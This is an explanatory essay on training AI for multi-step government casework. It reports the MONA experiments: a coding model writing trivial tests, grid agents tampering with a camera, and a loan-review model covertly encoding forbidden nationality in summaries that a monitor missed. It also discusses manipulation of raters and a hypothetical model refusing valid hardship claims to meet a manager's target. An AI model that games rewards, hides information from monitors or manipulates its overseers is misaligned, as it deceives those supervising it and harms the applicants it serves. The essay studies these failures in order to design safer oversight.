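Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards and changing only how far back each reward reinforced earlier actions. In the coding experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then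 wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It scored well in training, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA system scored lower during training but wrote better programs.

In the other toy problem, an agent in a simulated grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. MONA agents learned to push in one box and stop. When the researchers let rewards reinforce actions a few steps further back, agents generally became better at the task but also more likely to cheat, so the number of steps is a setting designers can adjust.

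### A loan test with a forbidden consideration

The remaining experiment is the closest to administrative law. A language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary.

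The researchers designed the data so that a system could score higher by breaking the rule. Comparing an applicant's income with their expenses predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. The system earned +1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise. A system that relied on income and expenses alone could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a much higher average suggested it was using nationality.

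| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for decisions | Well above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Penalty from the monitor (maximum 1) | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Reward fell sharply | Almost none |

The monitor found almost nothing wrong with either system. But the system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to encode information about nationality in its summaries in a way the monitor missed, and to use that information in its decisions. An agency that read only the summaries would have concluded that both systems obeyed the rule. The researchers found the difference by changing only the nationality in otherwise identical applications.

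MONA removed the incentive to covertly pass on nationality in the summary, because the summary's reward depended on the monitor's rating and not on the later decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether the monitor taught the system to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the system got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality covertly, probably because the original model already tended not to mention it. The reward for the final decision pushed the system to use nationality. An agency can still conclude with fair confidence that penalizing a system for mentioning a forbidden factor doesn't stop it from using that factor if doing so is rewarded later.

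Farquhar and colleagues also tried a different source of approval. Instead of asking a model to rate the summary, they gave the summary to a separate, fixed model and rewarded it according to that model's loan decision. The system again learned to pass on nationality, because its summaries could influence the fixed model. Approval protects against this kind of hack only to the extent that it doesn't depend on results. The researchers rank several ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

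| How the overseer decides whether to approve a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help her finish the case herself | The system can't learn much beyond what she could do |
| Predicts its usefulness if the system carries on | She may misjudge it |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team | The predictor may foresee a hack that raises the score, and rate it highly |
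| Finishes the case herself in a simulation and scores the result | The system can nudge her towards a hack |
| Lets the system finish the case and scores the result | Much the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases. It is also the most natural one for a hardship officer, since a supervisor reviewing a colleague's file asks much the same question.

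### What MONA gives up

A MONA system will almost always score lower on the measured reward than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. A system that reads an application and immediately issues a decision has only one step, so the quality of the officers' judgments matters far more than the choice between MONA and ordinary training. MONA is worth the lower score in casework that runs over weeks.

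The method also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It removes one incentive to cheat over several steps, but a system might still cheat by accident or because of a tendency it learned in earlier training.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for a property that matters so much to a developer that even rare hidden failures are intolerable, if the monitor might miss some. A ban on using nationality fits that description well. The agency also loses less than a company would by giving up brilliant but unfamiliar strategies, because the statute requires only an officer's judgment about hardship.

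### Can an official's judgment guide a more capable system?

Imitation limits a system to roughly the official's level. If officers overlook signs that a family is about to be evicted, a perfect copy will overlook them too, and the agency's caution in choosing imitation will harm the family. Models of people often do slightly better than the people they copy because they remove inconsistency, but that can't supply knowledge that no officer had.

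MONA offers a way past this limit. Suppose an officer would normally start by writing to the applicant's employer, and such cases go well 70% of the time. Another officer, rating possible steps, correctly judges that starting with a phone call to the landlord would raise this to 75% if the first officer handled everything afterwards. The system learns to phone the landlord, and makes the same kind of improvement at every later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way does at least as well on the chosen reward as the expert, here the first officer, if the ratings and the training are perfect. Real ratings won't be perfect, but the principle is sound because people can often recognise a better step they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

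Another method is to train a system to imitate an official who has AI to help her. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called imitative amplification. A person answers questions with help from a model, and developers train the model to imitate their joint answers. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. A benefits officer could have one copy of the model check the payslips, another read the medical letters and a third look for similar tribunal decisions, then weigh the results herself. The trained system would learn to do this team's hour of work in a minute. In theory, enough rounds would produce something like an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

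This keeps the method under human judgment while letting performance improve. It assumes that people can break a hard question into easier ones, and Hubinger notes that it would fail on problems that need flashes of insight. Most hardship files probably don't need them. A greater danger for an agency is that the helper models omit something. The officer can't weigh an illness that a model left out of its summary, and the next model would learn to decide without it. Officers would have to read some complete files in every round to catch such omissions.

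A different weakness of approval is that it can reward whatever merely looks right. Hubinger warns that a system trained for approval may produce convincing but useless ideas, and that this can go unnoticed if the failure takes a long time to appear. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA system still has an incentive to manipulate the person who rates its current step, and say that letting it explain the step before the rating could make this worse. Imitation is safer in this respect, because a system trained to match decisions officers have already made earns nothing for impressing anyone.

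An agency can reduce the problem by keeping steps small enough for an officer to check, and by having a second officer rate some of them from the original documents without seeing the system's explanation. It can also measure what happens to applicants, as long as it keeps those results out of the reward for individual steps. Managers could use the results to revise the guidance officers follow when rating steps. Outcomes would then influence the system only through changes that a person had read and could defend under the statute.

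The most serious objection is that an overseer may not understand a more capable system's steps. Field reports that Hinton compared the position to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. MONA partly addresses this. The officer should withhold approval from any step whose usefulness she can't see, so that training doesn't reward the system for it, even if she hasn't detected a hack. This rule is much easier to write into guidance than to follow. An officer with forty files a day will be tempted to trust a system with a good record, and once she approves steps on that basis, the protection is lost. AI assistance can help her understand more, but if she approves whatever the assistant recommends, the agency has the same problem with the assistant.

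For casework that takes many steps, the most defensible method at present is probably to train the system to imitate well-judged cases, then improve it using approval of individual steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a measured result is easier to defend when there are few steps and the result is nearly the whole purpose, as when an inspector decides which fruit sellers to visit.

### Faithfulness to whose intent?

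Agencies that buy a general-purpose model don't control most of its training, so the developer's aims matter too. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The other four values are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants a model to ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want and to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, under human oversight and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

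This is closer to procedural fidelity than to maximizing a score, and it allows for cases that no list of instructions covers. But it describes an aim, and an agency still has to test whether the training achieved it. Human intent can also differ from a legal mandate. Suppose a manager tells the system to reduce hardship spending by a tenth before April. A model faithful to that intent might start to treat thin evidence as a reason to refuse, even though the statute gives the officer a power to relieve hardship and *Padfield* forbids using it for a different purpose. The agency should therefore put the statute in the system's instructions, state that it overrides anything a manager adds, and run the same files with and without the manager's message to see whether any decisions change.
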